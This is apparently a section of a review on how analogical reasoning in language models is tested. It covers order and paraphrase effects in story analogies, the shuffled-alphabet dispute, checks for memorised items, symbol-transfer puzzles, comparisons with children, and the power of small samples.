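Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, noticed from GPT-4's detailed results that it was right more often when the correct story came first. They repeated the test on the far versions with GPT-4 and 240 people, each of whom answered six problems.

| | Right story first | Right story second | Total |
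|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Webb and colleagues | 16 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 75% |
| GPT-4, Lewis and Mitchell | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 86% |
| People, Lewis and Mitchell | 78% | 78% | 78% |

In the second study, GPT-4 answered 13 stories correctly in both orders and missed the other five only when the right story came second. If order made no difference, each of those five would have been equally likely to be missed in either order, and all five would be missed in the same order one time in 16. This result alone suggests that order matters, and it is more convincing because the earlier data show the same tendency.

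A model can show an order effect and still use relations. A solver that always chose the first story would score 18 when the right story came first and 0 when it came second. GPT-4's results would fit a solver that recognised the right story in 13 problems and chose the first story in the other five. The 86% average is therefore flattering, because it includes five answers that the model got right in only one order. A stricter score would count a problem only if the model chose correctly in both orders, which gives 13 of 18, or 72%.

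GPT-4 scored 27 out of 36 in Webb and colleagues' study and 31 in Lewis and Mitchell's, although the stories and the question were the same. Webb and colleagues typed the problems into the ChatGPT website, while Lewis and Mitchell used a fixed version of the model with its randomness setting at zero. Differences like these can evidently change several answers.

### The mule and the records

Lewis and Mitchell also suspected that the right stories were too easy to spot. In many problems, the right story follows the source sentence by sentence and the wrong one does not. Their example is about a mule that finds some pears:

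| Source | Right story | Wrong story | Right story, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julius the mule finds some pears on a window sill. | Cindy finds some records that she is curious about. | Cindy finds some records that she wants. | Cindy sees some records that she is curious about. |
| He thinks they are rotten. | She thinks they look bad. | They are too expensive. | She doubts they would be fun but wants to buy them to find out. |
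| He wants some, to see if he is right. | She wants to buy them, to see if she is right. | She gets over her disappointment. | Sadly, she can't afford them. |
| They are too high up. | They are too expensive. | She decides they are probably boring. | |
| He is too weak to jump. | She can't afford them. | She wouldn't listen to them even if she could afford them. | |
| He is disappointed. | She is disappointed. | | |
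| He falls asleep and dreams of pears. | | | |

Julius has a low opinion of the pears before he fails to get them, and so does Cindy in the right story. In the wrong story, she forms her low opinion afterwards, to console herself. But a solver could ignore this causal difference and just notice that the first six sentences of the source line up with the six sentences of the right story. As mentioned earlier, embedding similarity alone picks the right story in 78% of these problems.

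To remove the cue, Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct stories and changed nothing else. GPT-4's score fell from 31 out of 36 (86%) to 26 (72%), while people's fell from 78% to 70%. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that GPT models may be more sensitive to paraphrasing than people are.

The change also shortened Cindy's story from six sentences to three, while the wrong story kept its five. People did worse too, so either they had also been using the sentence parallels or the short versions left out something useful. A cleaner test would reword the right and wrong stories equally and keep their lengths similar.

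### What eighteen stories can show

The drop from 31 to 26 is 13.9 percentage points. If the 36 answers in each condition were independent samples, the standard error of the drop would be

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(.861 × .139)/36 + (.722 × .278)/36] = .094.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 19 points, on either side of the estimate, so the result is compatible with anything from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 32.

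The same quantities give the number of answers a tester would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × .320 / .0193 ≈ 130

independent answers. Smaller drops need many more. Detecting a fall from 86% to 76% takes about 240 answers per condition, and a fall from 86% to 81% takes about 860.

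The evidence that GPT-4 lost more than people did is weaker still. The difference was about 5 points, again with an interval of about 19 points either side. Confirming a difference of that size would take roughly 1,900 answers from the model and 1,900 from people in each condition. GPT-4 still scored about as well as people on the reworded stories, 72% against 70%.

All these figures assume independent answers, but Lewis and Mitchell's 36 answers come from 18 stories asked twice. A model that understands a story in one order will probably understand it in the other, so the second answer adds less information than a new story would. If a tester asks each story m times and the answers to one story have a correlation of ρ, then N answers are worth about

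N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In the extreme case of ρ = 1, the 36 answers are worth 18, and the interval around the drop widens to about 26 points either side.

Using the same stories in both conditions can also make the estimate more precise, because some stories are harder than others in any wording. The precision then depends on how many individual answers changed. If five right answers became wrong and nothing else changed, the interval would narrow to about 11 points. If ten became wrong and five wrong ones became right, the total would still fall by five, but the interval would be about 21 points. Both figures are rough because there are so few answers, but they show why a tester should publish the result for each story as well as the totals.

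Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few for useful statistics on these effects. They have much better evidence of brittleness from the digit matrices, because they could generate as many problems as they liked. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48% over more than a thousand problems, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the blank when asked, so it had understood the format. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected its accuracy. The final version of the paper has a narrower title, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, which is appropriate because the evidence comes from a single family of models.

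### Later tests with the same stories

In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) reused the 18 far problems. They asked four models from 2024 about each story 100 times, with the right story first in half the runs. The models could no longer call the two stories equal and had to choose one. In a second condition, the model first wrote hints about the stories and then chose with those hints in its prompt.

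| | Direct answer | With its own hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 74.7% |

The students in Webb and colleagues' study had scored 84.7%, so the two larger models matched them without hints and exceeded them with hints. The hints amount to a two-step chain of thought. In the published example, they explain that the source and Story A are both about revenge for an unfair decision, which nearly gives away the answer. The template for generating the hints also lists the correct story first. If the researchers always used that order, a preference for the first story would have improved the hints.

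Each percentage is based on 1,800 answers about only 18 stories. With a correlation of .5 between answers to the same story, 1,800 answers give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The repetition gives a precise estimate of how the models do on these stories, but much less information about how they would do on others. Balancing the order keeps a preference for the first story from distorting the average. However, Inani and colleagues don't report the two orders separately, so their results can't show whether the order effect persisted.

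The models did much worse than people on four of the stories. In one, Percy the mockingbird sings all summer and then performs for a squirrel, hoping for sunflower seeds. The squirrel refuses because Percy sings badly. In the correct match, a man who has spent all his money on travel gives his mother a present, hoping for a loan, and she refuses because the present is junk. In the incorrect one, she is angry that he wasted his time while she was working.

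Inani and colleagues suggest that the two candidates were too similar for the models to distinguish the reasons. Alternatively, the models may have known the material too well. A bird that sings all summer and begs for food in the cold recalls Aesop's grasshopper, which goes hungry because it wasted its time. The wrong story has the same moral. The mule problem contains a similar trap, since an animal that can't reach some fruit recalls the fox and the grapes, and in the wrong story Cindy consoles herself just as the fox does. Familiarity with old stories could therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it.

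De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated Webb and colleagues' experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model from 2023, and enlarged the story set until it had enough statistical power. They found the original effects again for stories and digit matrices, but the model did not beat people on letter strings. The original story result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-3 or of 18 particular stories. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests of order and wording on these stories with a current reasoning model, one that works through a long chain of thought before it answers.

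### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

The other main argument concerned letter strings. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that Webb and colleagues could not rule out memorisation, because the web contains many puzzles about the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West wrote new puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, which begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a and was listed in full in the prompt. They also changed the size of the step. If x y l k changes to x y l b, the last letter has moved two places along, so t n j r should change to t n j a.

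GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six categories. It did well only at deleting a repeated letter and at sorting, neither of which requires a new letter. The 121 students stayed highly accurate throughout. Lewis and Mitchell reported a similar gap in an earlier paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the models had failed at counting. To see that k and b are two places apart, a solver has to find their positions in an unfamiliar list, and GPT-4 identified such distances correctly only 10.8% of the time. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people. The version without the code tool solved 21.7% of the problems, and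 the version with it solved 22.5% when told not to use it, so the improvement came from running code. Chain of thought helped less than running code did.

In the supplement to Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint, GPT-4 with code still got nine out of ten problems of one type wrong. In those nine, it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure the step in the example. In the tenth, it measured the step and answered correctly.

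Lewis and Mitchell answered that the problems don't require counting, only an understanding of which letter comes before or after another in the given alphabet. They tested this separately by asking the models for the letter before or after a given one. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly 100% of the time and the previous letter 97% of the time. Yet averaged over all their alphabets, it solved only 45% of the simplest analogies, compared with 75% for people. On harder problems, people also did badly and the gap was smaller.

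Hodel and West showed that GPT-3's success did not carry over to an unfamiliar alphabet, although this alone doesn't mean that it had memorised the familiar puzzles. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 with a code tool could infer the rule and apply it, which rules out a general inability to solve such analogies. But their explanation fits the two-step problems best. Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems often required only the next letter, which the model could name when asked directly. Counting is also hard to separate from analogy here, because noticing that a letter has moved two places is part of working out which relation to carry over.

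The dispute is largely outdated for current models. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on 1,200 of these problems each, apparently without a code tool.

| | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
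| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

All the models except GLM-5.3 scored above the human average of 51.5% on the two-step problems. The general claim that language models fail on shuffled alphabets is no longer true. Long and colleagues' study is also limited, because they used a single alphabet and did not test stories.

Some of the lower scores may also arise because Long and colleagues counted only the intended answer as correct. In one type of problem, the solver must repair a sequence that contains a wrong letter, and Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% of the two-step versions right. These problems often have a second valid rule, such as "put an f in fourth place". Webb and colleagues found that all ten of GPT-4's errors on the two-step versions followed a valid alternative rule, as did six of its ten errors on the one-step versions. Long and colleagues' scores therefore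 don't show whether a model failed to find any rule or chose a different one.

### Testing for memorised items

The 18 stories are more than thirty years old and anyone can download them, so a model's training data may include both the stories and the answers. There are several ways to check for this.

The simplest way to check whether a model has already seen a test item is to ask it. Webb and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, and Hodel and West reasonably call the result weak evidence. A model can fail to report something it has learned, or wrongly report that something new is familiar. When Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for examples of letter-string puzzles, it produced some. This suggests that its training data included such puzzles, but doesn't show which ones.

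A more objective method is to hide a word that is impossible to guess from context and ask the model to restore it. If a tester blanks out the country's name in the computer story and the model supplies "Zerdia", it has almost certainly seen the text. The tester should include some newly written stories for comparison, since models sometimes guess well.

This method detects only verbatim memory. A model that can't restore the name could still have learned from a summary, a translation or a discussion of the experiment that the right story is the one where the missiles miss, so failing the test doesn't show that the item is new to the model. The missing-line test that Ichien and colleagues used on Serbian poems has the same limitation.

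Dates can also help show whether a model may have seen the problems in training. Hodel and West put their problems online in August 2023, before the training data of Webb and colleagues' GPT-4 ended. Webb and colleagues therefore ran an older version whose data ended in April 2023, and it scored about the same. But they did this without code, where both versions did badly, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether memory had helped with the good scores. In a better check, they shuffled the alphabet again, and GPT-4 with code did almost equally well on the new problems.

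New material is the best protection against memorised answers, but once it is published, later models may be trained on it. Long and colleagues used problems that had been public for years, so some of them might have been in GPT-5.4's training data. A fresh shuffle would have removed that doubt with almost no effort. New stories take more work, and a tester has to try them on people to make sure they aren't harder than the old ones. If a model does much worse on the new stories and people don't, it has probably memorised some of the old ones.

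A tester can also change an item so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. The existing materials make this easy in Karla's case. In the wrong version of the near story, an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers in return for a promise, and he then shoots her with a bolt that carries them. If this story replaces Karla's as the source, the correct match becomes the Zerdia story in which the attack succeeds. Because the two candidates stay the same, a model that relies on memory, or on some clue in the candidates, will tend to give the old answer.

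### A procedure for checking robustness

The following order puts the checks that could invalidate the others first:

1. **Choose the smallest drop that matters and calculate the number of items.** For stories, this means different stories. Asking the same ones again doesn't replace them.
2. **Write new items and keep them offline.** Write down which parts of the two sides correspond, and have people confirm the answers. Include some published items for comparison.
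3. **Check that the model understands the format.** Ask for the next letter in a new alphabet or the position of a blank before testing analogies that depend on it. If the task needs counting or another separate skill, test that skill on its own or provide a tool for it.
4. **Remove the source and ask the model to choose anyway.** If it still does better than chance, it remembers the items or the candidates contain a clue. Fix this before going further.
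5. **Present the candidates in every order.** The researchers behind *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* asked each question with three options in all six possible orders, because models sometimes changed their answers. Report each order separately, along with the share of items that the model gets right in all of them.
6. **Reword the stories without changing the relations.** Treat right and wrong candidates alike, keep their lengths similar, and ask people whether the meaning has stayed the same. In some items, give the wrong story the closer sentence-by-sentence match.
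7. **Change the relations and keep the wording close.** Reverse a cause or replace the source, so that the other candidate becomes correct. The model's answer should now change. Without this step, a model that always gives the same answer for a bad reason looks robust.
8. **Give people the same versions.** If their scores fall as much as the model's, the new version is probably harder or less clear.
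9. **Analyse the results by story.** Compare each story with its own altered version. To estimate the uncertainty, draw whole stories at random with replacement, recalculate the drop, and repeat this many times. Publish the individual answers with the exact model version, settings and tools.

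## Testing transfer from words to unfamiliar symbols

A model may solve even a newly written word analogy through lexical association, because it has seen the answer word in many other texts. Johnson and colleagues found that a model can often pick the answer after seeing only half of the question. A tester can avoid this problem by using answers that have no prior association with the words in the question. For example, a puzzle might pair dog with X, puppy with x and cat with Y, and ask for the partner of kitten. The answer is y, a letter that a model is unlikely to have learned to associate with kittens.

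The words are the source and the symbols are the target. The solver has to notice that a puppy is a young dog and a kitten a young cat, work out that lower case marks the young animal, and apply this to Y. Because kittens are small, the solver might guess that the answer is a lower-case letter, but would still have to work out which one. Musker and colleagues, who designed the puzzle, also used codes without any such hint. In one, square is E K C, rectangle is E % K % C and circle is C K E, so oval should be C % K % E.

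They ran two studies, one on relations between words, like the dog puzzle, and one on properties of single words. The first had 132 participants and the second 62, all students at Brown University and most of them undergraduates. Each person solved four puzzles of one type and saw the expected answer after each. The seven models, released between 2022 and 2024, got the same puzzles with the earlier answers left in the prompt. The instructions called the symbols "drawings" and didn't mention analogy.

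### What each control isolates

In the basic version of the relations study, Pythia-12B never gave the expected answer. Falcon-40B gave it about 10% of the time, GPT-3 50% and Claude 2 60%. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B did not score significantly below people, so the researchers focused on those three.

Because y is easy to guess from X, x and Y alone, a good score on the basic version is weak evidence of mapping. Musker and colleagues therefore altered the puzzles in several ways. Applied to the dog puzzle, their controls look like this:

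| Version | Rows | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | dog X, puppy x, cat Y, kitten ? | – |
| Shuffled rows | puppy x, cat Y, dog X, kitten ? | Whether the solver needs related words to be next to each other |
| Irrelevant row | dog X, puppy x, pillow A P, cat Y, kitten ? | Whether the solver can ignore a row that belongs to no pair |
| Symbols alone | X, x, Y, ? | How far the symbols give away the answer |
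| Unrelated words | banana X, fireplace x, bean Y, plug ? | Whether the solver can disregard words that form no pattern |
| Unrelated last word | dog X, puppy x, cat Y, lime ? | Whether the solver gives up on the words when they stop making sense |

Shuffling the rows barely affected people but sharply lowered the scores of all three models (p < .001 for each). In the basic version, the lower-case letter always comes right after its capital, so a solver that relies on this order, rather than pairing puppy with dog by meaning, has trouble once the rows move. Adding the irrelevant row lowered scores by roughly 25 percentage points for both people and models.

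The models differed most from people when the words were unrelated. People scored about 15 points lower than in the basic version, Claude 3 about 50 and GPT-4 about 60. GPT-4 solved 90% of the puzzles without words, so it could complete the pattern but often failed to when unrelated words were added. People seem to have recognised that banana and fireplace had nothing to do with each other and relied on the symbols. The human evidence is limited, however, because only eight people took this version and six took a variant that also shuffled the rows.

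The wording of the prompt may account for part of this difference. The instruction is to supply the drawing that goes with the last word, which directs attention to a word the solver should ignore. When Musker and colleagues made small changes to GPT-4's prompt on the puzzles with an unrelated last word, its score ranged from almost 0 to nearly 40%. Asking it to complete a pattern rather than supply the drawing for a word raised its score considerably. People scored about 40% on these puzzles with the original instruction. With symbols alone, GPT-4's score ranged from about 20% to about 100%, depending mainly on whether the prompt made clear that a row was missing.

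### Puzzles that the symbols cannot solve

The strongest control makes the words necessary. In this example, the solver has to find the symbols for hat:

| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| pants | H # H |
| glove | X # X |
| torso | V |
| foot | Z |
| head | M |
| shirt | V # V |
| hat | ? |

A shirt covers the torso, and its code is the torso's letter written twice with # in between. A hat covers the head, so the answer is M # M. Someone who saw only the symbols could tell that single letters and doubled ones come in pairs, but H, X, Z # Z and M # M would look like equally good completions, so the chance of success without the words is 25%.

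These are the approximate scores on the versions for which Musker and colleagues give figures:

| | People | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols alone | 90% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Unrelated last word | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Clothing and similar puzzles | 70% | 70% | 35% | 35% |

GPT-4 did as well as people on symbols alone but only half as well when it needed the words. Suppose a solver uses the words correctly on a share r of the clothing puzzles and otherwise picks one of the four completions at random. Its score is then r + (1 − r)/4, which gives

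r = (score − .25) / .75.

The value of r is .60 for people and Claude 3, and .13 for GPT-4 and Llama. These values are rough, because real solvers make other mistakes too. But they show that a basic score can miss large differences, since all three models had seemed close to people on the basic version.

Claude 3's trouble with shuffled rows can't be a general inability to connect words across a gap. In the clothing puzzle, two other rows separate the torso and shirt rows, yet Claude 3 did as well as people on puzzles of this type.

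### Coding legs and mammals

In the study of properties, the symbols depend on facts about each word. The hardest version combines a number with a category:

| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| horse | `****` |
| cat | `****` |
| ant | `!!!!!!` |
| bee | `!!!!!!` |
| chicken | `!!` |
| spider | `!!!!!!!!` |
| dog | `****` |
| human | ? |

The number of symbols matches the number of legs, and the asterisk marks mammals. A human is a two-legged mammal, so the expected answer is `**`. No row contains that answer, so the solver has to take the number from the chicken and the symbol from the horse, and ignore everything else it knows about these animals, such as what they eat. Petersen and colleagues call this re-representation, and Musker and colleagues argue that no existing theory or program explains how people do it with everyday concepts.

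However, this puzzle has a second reasonable answer. Every animal with asterisks has four legs, and every animal with exclamation marks has some other number, so a solver could conclude that the asterisk means "four-legged" and answer `!!`. The expected rule is less redundant, since the number of symbols already shows which animals have four legs, but only an extra row, such as a frog with four exclamation marks, would rule out the alternative. Musker and colleagues recognise that analogies can have several defensible solutions, so they report how often an answer matched their key and avoid the word "accuracy".

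The other versions used one category (mammal or not), two categories (such as sex and generation for members of a family) or a number alone. The matches were approximately as follows:

| | One category | Two categories | Number | Number and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 70% | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| Llama 405B | 40–50% | 40–50% | 40–50% | 20% |

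Musker and colleagues give only a range for Claude 3, so its row comes from their regression results. For one category, the coefficient is −0.81, so Claude 3's odds of matching the key were e^−0.81 = .44 times people's. People matched it 70% of the time, which is odds of .7/.3 = 2.33, so Claude 3's odds were about 1.04, or a match rate of 51%.

The researchers conclude that Claude 3 performed as well as people in all four versions, because no difference was statistically significant. This overstates the result for one version, where Claude 3 scored about 20 points lower than people and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .06). With only 16 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The claim is better supported for the other three versions, where Claude 3 scored close to people or above them.

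GPT-4's low scores on numbers are more simply explained by trouble writing numbers as rows of symbols than by a failure of analogy. In a puzzle where the number of asterisks stood for the number of wheels, it could not reliably write four asterisks for a car. It also got simple sums wrong when the numbers were written as rows of asterisks, with no words involved. It handled two categories at once better than people did, so combining properties was not the difficulty.

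### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Musker and colleagues use these results to ask what language models can contribute to the study of human thought. A how-possibly explanation shows one way an ability could arise, and a how-actually explanation identifies the way it does arise in people. For instance, a calculator shows that electronic circuits can multiply, but it doesn't explain how children multiply, partly because children get 7 × 8 wrong more often than 2 × 3 and calculators don't.

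They suggest that language models may provide a how-possibly explanation of analogy. Nobody built a component for analogy into Claude 3, yet it picks out the properties of a dog that matter in a given puzzle. This counts against the view that a neural network can't handle analogies robustly unless its designers add a component for manipulating symbols. But the models' responses to shuffled rows and unrelated words make a how-actually explanation unlikely.

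In the relations study, about three quarters of people's wrong answers copied a row, scrambled the right answer or mixed symbols from several rows. GPT-4's errors were much the same. Claude 3's scores on the clothing puzzles were the closest to people's, but its errors in the relations study were the least like theirs, with 64% falling outside these categories.

A score alone isn't enough to support even the how-possibly claim, because it shows only that something in the network produces right answers, and an explanation has to describe what that something is. Musker and colleagues concede that the models could be using a large collection of rules of thumb, although they think this is increasingly unlikely. Different reactions also don't prove that the underlying process is different, since two people who reason in the same way would score differently on the leg puzzles if one of them couldn't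 count.

### Children, adults and three alphabets

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, reached a more negative conclusion about transfer. They gave letter-string puzzles to 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models from 2024. Everyone solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then equivalent ones in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols that begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. The simplest puzzle looks like this in each:

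| Alphabet | Example | Puzzle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | a b changes to a c | g h | g i |
| Greek | α β changes to α γ | ζ η | ζ θ |
| Symbols | `* @` changes to `* %` | `~ $` | `~ {` |

Other puzzles moved a letter back one place or forward two, or also repeated letters. Both people and models could see the full alphabet, so neither had to memorise it. The children knew the new alphabets as "secret code" letters. The models read the Greek letters as names (alpha, beta), which they could list in order.

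| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models beat the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four scored well below them on symbols. The children had the advantage there because their scores didn't drop at all with unfamiliar material. They weren't exceptionally good at the puzzles, since the average child got a third of them wrong in every alphabet.

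### Why the models failed to transfer

Stevenson and colleagues first tested whether the models could follow the order of the new alphabets. They showed each model an alphabet and asked which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did badly with the symbols, which could explain its low score on the analogies. Claude 3.5 did well with all three alphabets but often failed to use this ability when solving analogies.

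The researchers then tested each rule separately. All the models could repeat symbols, which doesn't depend on the symbols' order. They sometimes succeeded at moving forward one place in the symbol list, but had trouble moving forward two places or moving back. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a flexible concept of an alphabet as an ordered sequence, which a child can apply to any new list. They also point out that models learn to predict the next token, which may make the next item easier to find than the previous one.

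Moving backwards is harder for some models even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a Gemma model on puzzles in which b c d changes to a c d. After two solved examples, the model got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter. So unfamiliar symbols probably made an existing weakness worse.

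The order of the symbols also affected the scores. Every character has a standard number, its Unicode value, and the Greek letters follow this numbering while the invented list did not. When Stevenson and colleagues rearranged the symbols by Unicode value, Claude 3.5's score rose from 40% to 72%, matching its Greek score in the same small test. Gemma's score rose from 4% to 36% and Llama's only from 20% to 28%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 60%. Claude 3.5 could evidently use a list of symbols as an alphabet, but it relied on an order that may have appeared in its training data. This supports the researchers' view that the models' concept of an alphabet was tied to familiar examples.

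If a b changes to a c c, the expected answer for g h is g i i, but a solver could also replace the last letter with two c's and answer g c c. Stevenson and colleagues scored such literal answers as wrong, though they acknowledge that they can be considered correct. People almost never answered this way, but literal answers made up 13% of GPT-4o's responses and 21% of Gemma's. Counting them as correct would raise GPT-4o's overall score from 65% to 78%, above the children's 66%. The published figures don't show how many literal answers were in the symbol puzzles, so it is unknown how counting them would affect the drop between alphabets.

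### Comparing the two results

Musker and colleagues found a model that roughly kept up with students, while Stevenson and colleagues found that no model kept up with eight-year-olds. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Musker and colleagues | Stevenson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Familiar words | Puzzles in the Latin alphabet |
| Target | Symbols in the same puzzle | Separate puzzles in another alphabet |
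| Work with the symbols | Copy, repeat or rearrange them as the examples show | Move through an unfamiliar order |
| Best models | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Llama 405B | Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B |
| Room for written reasoning | Little (a request for only the answer) | Almost none (ten tokens) |

The most important difference seems to be the task. The symbols in the dog or leg puzzles need no order, and the rows show everything the solver has to do with them. Stevenson and colleagues' models also had no trouble with unfamiliar symbols when they only had to repeat them, but they failed when the answer depended on a symbol's position in a new list. The puzzles with words never required the solver to use such a position.

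"Transfer" also means different things in the two studies. The dog puzzle requires solvers to connect words with symbols. In Stevenson and colleagues' study, each puzzle can be solved within its own alphabet, without matching letters to symbols. Their test measures whether a skill carries over to new material. We can reasonably expect this of someone who understands the puzzles, but it doesn't require mapping between two domains.

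Stevenson and colleagues got worse results than Musker and colleagues even though their models were as new or newer, so the age of the models can't explain the difference. Both studies used older models, though, which limits what they show about current ones. The best current models can handle a shuffled Latin alphabet. Long and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 98% of the problems that involved moving back one place. But letters in a new order may still be easier than punctuation marks, and nobody seems to have published results for a current frontier model on Stevenson and colleagues' symbols or Musker and colleagues' puzzles.

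Prompting had large effects that varied from model to model. Stevenson and colleagues normally left a model's earlier puzzles and answers in the prompt, since people would remember theirs. This generally helped, but in a smaller test Llama solved only 20% of the symbol puzzles with the earlier ones in the prompt and 43% without them, which was still below the children's level.

Chain of thought made Claude 3 worse across Musker and colleagues' puzzles. When asked about the oval, it invented a rule that the code's first letter comes from the shape's name, and gave answers such as O K O. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, solved the same puzzle correctly. This is only one puzzle, but Long and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning helps such models. GPT-5.4 scored 89% on the one-step problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 99% at its highest. Written reasoning seems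 to help models trained to use it, and both earlier studies largely tested models without it.

### Relevance to metaphor and science

The symbol puzzles test the ability to see a familiar thing in an unusual way, which metaphor and science also require. When a model solves puzzles that can't be solved from the symbols alone, association between words is an unlikely explanation. But Petersen and colleagues caution that Musker and colleagues' puzzles are a single experimental set-up, and that models should show the ability on a wider range of problems.

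The puzzles leave out much of what makes a distant analogy difficult. Being a mammal and having four legs are attributes of one animal, in Gentner's terms, so the leg puzzle requires no relations between objects in the source. The dog and clothing puzzles use only one relation at a time, unlike the connected system of mass, attraction and orbit in the atom analogy. The examples also show the solver most of the correspondences. In science, a good solver has to notice when facts about the target contradict the analogy, but a row of asterisks has no independent facts that could do so.

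Failure on symbols is equally hard to generalise from. A model that loses track of positions in a list of punctuation marks could still understand why a cemetery is like a sad theatre, because that comparison requires knowledge of cemeteries and theatres but no counting or ordering.

A closer test would keep the unfamiliar names but give the target a structure. The source could be a path across a lawn that gets barer as more people walk on it and attracts more people as it gets barer. The target could be an invented system in which glims settle on a dorb, each glim makes the dorb more florn, and glims prefer florn dorbs. If people stay off the path for a season, the grass grows back and fewer people use it afterwards. The model should infer that a dorb without glims becomes less florn and then attracts fewer glims.

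The solver would have no grounds for this conclusion without the path, so removing the source is again a useful control. The tester could also add that a dorb never becomes less florn once glims have settled on it. A model that understood the analogy should then withdraw the inference but keep the rest of the mapping.

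## Testing whether a model finds or invents a distant source

Most tests of analogy supply both domains. A scientist with something new to explain has only the target and must find a source among everything else they know. A model that maps well between two given stories would be little help with this if it never came up with the right source. To test whether a model can find a source, a tester can give it a collection of possible sources to choose from, or give it only the target and judge the analogies it produces.

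### The radiation problem

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker had published in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. How can the doctor use rays to destroy the tumour without destroying the healthy tissue?

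Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each along a different road, so that they reach the fortress together. The doctor can do something similar by aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

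The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the general to the doctor and the army to the rays, but the match isn't perfect. Gick and Holyoak point out that a large army would be destroyed on the road, whereas strong rays would destroy the tissue they pass through. Solvers also aren't told that there are many paths into the body, and dividing the rays probably takes several machines. They therefore have to adapt the general's plan as well as copy it.

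In this and a later set of experiments, about 10% of people found the solution without any story and about 30% found it after reading the fortress story (summarised in Pedone et al., 2001). When the experimenters then hinted that the story might help, roughly another 50% found it, for a total of about 80%. Researchers often compare results with and without a hint to study retrieval (Novick and Holyoak, 1991). The hint tells people that something they read earlier is relevant, but they still have to work out how.

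These rates give a rough idea of how hard each step is. Suppose 10% of people solve the problem unaided. The others solve it only if they notice that the story is relevant, with probability n, and then map it correctly, with probability m. Then

without a hint: .10 + .90nm = .30

with a hint: .10 + .90m = .80,

so m is about .78 and n about .29. On these assumptions, more than three quarters of people could use the story, but fewer than a third noticed its relevance by themselves. The true gap may be a little smaller, because people who got the hint had already spent time on the problem.

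The radiation problem is no longer a good test for language models, because textbooks have printed the solution for decades. Models also don't have to recall the fortress story, as people do, because the full text is still in their input. If a model uses the story without a hint, it has identified the story as relevant, but this doesn't show that it could have retrieved a similar story from its training.

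### AnaloBench and the size of the collection

*ANALOBENCH* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could pick out an analogous story from a collection. Four of the researchers wrote the material by hand. Each was given a sentence, often an idiom, and wrote an analogous one about something else, using three random words to make it less predictable. Sentences with the same relational core were then grouped into clusters. One cluster included "You can't pour from an empty cup", "A fallen tree cannot provide shade" and "It's hard to love with a broken heart".

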